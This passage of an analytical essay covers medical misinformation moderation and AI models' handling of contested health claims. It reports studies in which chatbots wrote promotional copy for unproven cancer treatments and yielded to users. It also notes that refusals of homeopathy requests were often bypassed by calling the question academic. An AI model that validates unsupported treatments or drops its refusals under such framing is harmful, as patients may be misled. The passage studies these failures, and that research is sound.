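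Lead Stories had reasons to worry about the article. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, complained that the headline oversold the whistleblower and overstated the danger. In *Context Matters* (2022), Lead Stories pointed out that Ventavia ran only 3 of the trial's 153 sites, and that many people had misread the article as proof that Pfizer committed fraud. The official account of Sputnik V, a competing Russian vaccine, said that Pfizer had "falsified data", which the article hadn't claimed. Miguel Hernán, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought that the journal should have started with the number of sites and that Ventavia's problems probably made the vaccine look worse than it was.

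Adding the number of sites was a fair correction. But the fact check supported its central claim, that the flaws didn't disqualify the trial's data, by quoting a spokesperson for Pfizer, the party with the most to lose. It also noted that Jackson did not "express unreserved support for covid vaccines", which has no bearing on whether her documents were genuine. Lead Stories gave too much weight to an interested party's assurance and held a critic's opinions against her evidence. Coombes and Davies work for *The BMJ*, so they are interested parties too, but readers can check the passages they quote.

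Miller, of Lead Stories, which applied the label, told the journal that he believed the rating didn't reduce an article's distribution, but that he might be wrong. One Facebook group received a notice calling the article "partly false", a harsher rating than the one Lead Stories had given. Appealing was difficult because, as the digital rights group EFF points out, Facebook left appeals to the fact-checkers whose ratings publishers were disputing.

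In October 2021, Instagram warned users who tried to tag Cochrane that it had posted false content. Cochrane never received an explanation. Its spokesperson suspected that users or software had reacted to its review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. If so, Instagram had treated a review of claims about ivermectin as if it were making those claims.

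Platforms later abandoned many of these rules. In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing claims that people had made the coronavirus, three months after it had banned them. According to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*, YouTube ended its separate COVID-19 restrictions in 2024 and announced in September 2025 that creators banned under them could return. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025. These reversals don't show that the old rules were medically wrong, because the companies were also under strong political pressure.

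When Meta relaxed its rules, it let through more false claims but did not end wrongful removals. In November 2026, *The Guardian* investigated Crunchy Moms, a Facebook group with nearly half a million members, according to H G's *Meta, Misinformation and Children's Health* (2026). A summary of the investigation, reposted by Sommer (2026), says the newspaper reported more than 50 posts to Meta for breaking its policies and never got a reply. IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that Meta has also allowed Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation it banned in 2022, to return. Yet Pinsof and York, in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (2026), complain that Meta still removes posts in which people simply discuss prescription drugs, abortion care or their own medical experiences.

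In one incident from that summary, a parent in Pennsylvania asked the Crunchy Moms group whether to vaccinate a toddler against measles. Meta's AI summarised the replies as calling the vaccine "unnecessary or even harmful". This may have described the thread accurately, but it presented a view that very few doctors hold without mentioning what the rest believe. A model that searches the web can make the same mistake if it treats the number of retrieved pages supporting a claim as a measure of medical opinion.

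### The case for firm rules

A firm rule is a fixed list of claims that a platform removes or a model refuses to support. The argument for such rules is strongest when acting on a false claim can cause serious, irreversible harm. For example, some Crunchy Moms members recommended black salve, a corrosive paste, for skin cancer. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Johnson and colleagues in which cancer patients who chose alternative medicine over standard treatment had substantially worse outcomes. Firm rules could also protect frightened patients, who may not have time to weigh both sides.

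Rules also make a model harder to persuade. A suitable-sounding method can persuade a model that judges every claim afresh, as it did in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, but a model with a firm rule against recommending black salve will refuse however well the seller writes.

The main objection is that a rule reflects only what its writers believed at the time. A rule against denying that acid causes ulcers would have seemed sensible in 1983. A rule against one claim also tends to be applied to the whole topic, as may have happened to Cochrane. The people who enforce rules can also have interests of their own. Gary Schwitzer, who runs a website that grades health journalism, told *The BMJ* that a fact-checker working for a company in a credibility crisis is under pressure "to come up with problems".

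Firm rules make most sense for a short list of dangerous actions that researchers have tested thoroughly, such as treating cancer with black salve. They are poorly suited to criticism of a trial, disagreement about how well a drug works, or a new theory about what causes a disease. A review date for each rule would limit the damage when the evidence changes.

### A detector that is right 93% of the time

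A detector can look good while suppressing many minority views. Suppose it checks 10,000 medical claims and flags those it classifies as unsupported commercial claims.

| Type of claim | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported commercial claims | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Legitimate minority views | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Mainstream claims | 8,800 | 440 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,370 | 13.7% |

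The detector correctly classifies 850 commercial claims, 120 minority views and 8,360 mainstream claims, or 93.3% of the total. Of the 1,370 claims it flags as commercial, 850 are, so its precision is 62%. If the system omits whatever the detector flags, it omits 80 of the 200 minority views, a false suppression rate of 40%.

The high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy also barely depends on how the detector treats the minority views. It would be 92.1% if the detector flagged all 200 of them and 94.1% if it flagged none. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the difference, and could also miss it in the false positive rate, which is 520 / 9,000, or 5.8%.

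The 440 mistakes about mainstream claims are also less serious than their number suggests. If a system drops one page that recommends exercise for back pain, the reader will find the same advice on hundreds of others. But a minority view may appear on only one or two pages, so a single mistake can remove it completely.

### How models handle contested medical questions

Researchers have recently tested mostly for the opposite error, in which a chatbot validates a patient's unsupported treatment choice. Kouzy and colleagues tested 14 models, all now old, between March and September 2025. They asked five questions about each of 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones, such as laetrile and colloidal silver. Each question had a positive and a negative version that differed by only a few words. In one question, a friend's cancer had either "improved" or "worsened" after the treatment.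 In the last question, they asked the model to write promotional content for a blog.

GPT-5-mini then graded the answers. It rated 14.4% of conversations unsafe when the user promoted an alternative treatment or questioned a standard one, compared with 5.1% when the user's view matched the evidence. The rates ranged from 0.8% for the safest models to 36.8% for a small version of DeepSeek R1. In a check of 88 conversations, GPT-5-mini put 69% in the best category, while human annotators put 48% there, so the true unsafe rates may be higher.

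Models actively endorsed harmful content in only 43 of the 1,272 conversations, which is some comfort for patients who ask a chatbot for advice. But in 105 of the 125 unsafe conversations, the model had written promotional material for an unproven therapy, so a clinic could have used several of these models to write its sales pages.

The grading rules leave little room for legitimate minority views, and a model that rejected every unorthodox view would do very well on this test. An answer about an unproven treatment got full marks for accuracy only if it began with an "immediate, unequivocal refutation". That is right for black salve, but the list also included CBD oil, which comes from cannabis. Researchers have run early trials of cannabis compounds against brain tumours, so it would be accurate to call that use unproven but not refuted. The rules also counted any questioning of a standard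 treatment as a departure from the evidence, even for removal of the prostate. Yet a large British trial found that after 15 years, about 3% of men with early prostate cancer had died of it, whether they had surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring, so a man who asks whether he can avoid the operation may be well informed.

*CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical models in several languages, has a similar weakness. To check whether models give in to users, *CLINIC* uses questions that a language model wrote around a list of "pseudoscience beliefs". Most items on the list, such as crystal healing for cancer, clearly belong there, but it also includes the idea that fluoride in water is toxic to the brain. In 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the level recommended for American tap water, are associated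 with lower IQ in children. It didn't have enough data to judge the recommended level. One sample question has a doctor say that vaccines are "only 50% effective", which is badly wrong for measles but about right for flu in many years. A model trained to contradict such statements would learn to be wrong about some of them.

A matched-pair test doesn't need a list of forbidden beliefs. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) took 368 treatment-condition pairs from medical reviews and produced 11,776 questions in matching positive and negative versions. Each model answered both versions from the same documents, so its conclusion should have stayed the same. Kouzy and colleagues report that the two versions could produce contradictory conclusions, and that longer conversations made this worse. Such a test can show whether a model yields to the user in either direction, but not whether a consistent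 conclusion is fair to a minority view.

Chatbots also go along with requests for homeopathy. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) gave four free chatbots the notes from 100 cases and asked each for a homeopathic remedy. They recorded only 17 refusals, and could often get around a refusal by explaining that the question was academic. They concluded that consumers are unlikely to get results comparable to a live practitioner's. This conclusion deserves less weight because the researchers work for a foundation that runs a homeopathy school and clinic. They also used the practitioner's choice of remedy as the standard, whether or not the patient got better. The refusal count is more credible, since it does little to serve their interests.

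When doctors disagree, a model's answers usually don't reveal it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models to make the same clinical decisions ten times each and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. For a choice between two options, entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if they split evenly. The median for a panel of physicians was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was 0. A patient who asks ten times and gets the same answer could easily conclude that the matter is settled, even though more than a quarter of doctors might choose differently.

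Combining several models can make this worse. In some medical systems, a group of AI agents discusses a question before answering. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that with the model Qwen3-32B, discussion of hard questions raised the share of unanimous answers from 60.7% to 94.4%. But agreement became almost useless as a sign that an answer was right. A measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 63 to 53, where 50 is no better than chance. A developer who relied on disagreement between agents to find contested questions would miss most of them after the discussion.

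### Safeguards for minority views

A system can rate a study's methods and results before it learns who wrote or paid for it, then discount the claim if the source has an interest in it. Robinson and colleagues' harness used a similar separation and protected models from most bad advice, but nobody has shown that this works for medical dissent. The rating also has to depend on the data, not on whether the claim matches the guidelines. This separation would have helped in judging *The BMJ*'s documents, whose value didn't depend on Jackson's opinion of vaccines.

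Models should state who holds a view and on what grounds. In 1985, a good answer about ulcers might have been: "Most specialists treat ulcers as an acid problem. Two researchers in Perth have grown a bacterium from patients' stomachs and think it is the cause, but no large trial has tested whether killing it cures ulcers." This would have been accurate whichever side turned out to be right. The same approach wouldn't make homeopathy look credible, because an honest answer would mention that its supporters include the people who sell it and that reviews have found no reliable benefit. The physician study supports this safeguard indirectly, since models don't convey disagreement unless they state it. Whether patients make better decisions after reading such answers is untested.

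**A chatbot should label a claim when removing it isn't necessary**, which means including the view and describing its standing. *The BMJ*'s article had more than 123,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook despite the warning, so the label did less damage than deletion would have. Jillian York of EFF told the journal that fact-checking was far better than taking content down, though she worried about its effect on legitimate sources. A label can still mislead, as "partly false" did. "Only 3 of the 153 trial sites were involved" would have informed readers better than "missing context". The evidence for this safeguard is a single dispute, and neither side measured whether the label corrected anyone's misunderstanding.

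The same test should apply to mainstream sellers, and the opioid case is the best argument for this. A model that discounted claims from supplement shops but accepted those from drug companies and the societies they fund would have repeated the reassurance about addiction. Agreement among experts is normally good evidence, but it is weaker when the experts rely on the same poor source or take money from the same company. Developers can test for equal treatment with matched pairs of prompts, for instance by attributing the same trial to a large drug maker in one and a small clinic in the other. The model should discount both by a similar amount if each funder had the same control over the trial and the same amount to gain.

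Evaluations should report error rates for minority views separately. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) does something close to this. It counts a failure when a group of AI agents adopts the majority's wrong answer over a minority's right one, but not when the group rejects a minority that was wrong. That works for exam questions with known answers. In a live dispute the answer isn't known, so testers have to judge whether a view rests on grounds that can be checked. Ideally they would do this with reviewers from both sides of the dispute, and they should publish how often the reviewers agree.

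A random sample of claims usually contains too few minority views to estimate the false suppression rate precisely. In the invented example, a sample of 500 claims would include only about 10 minority views. If the detector flagged 4 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 17% to 69%. Testing all 200 minority views would narrow the interval to about 33% to 47% at the same rate, which is precise enough to show whether a new version of the detector has made a large improvement.
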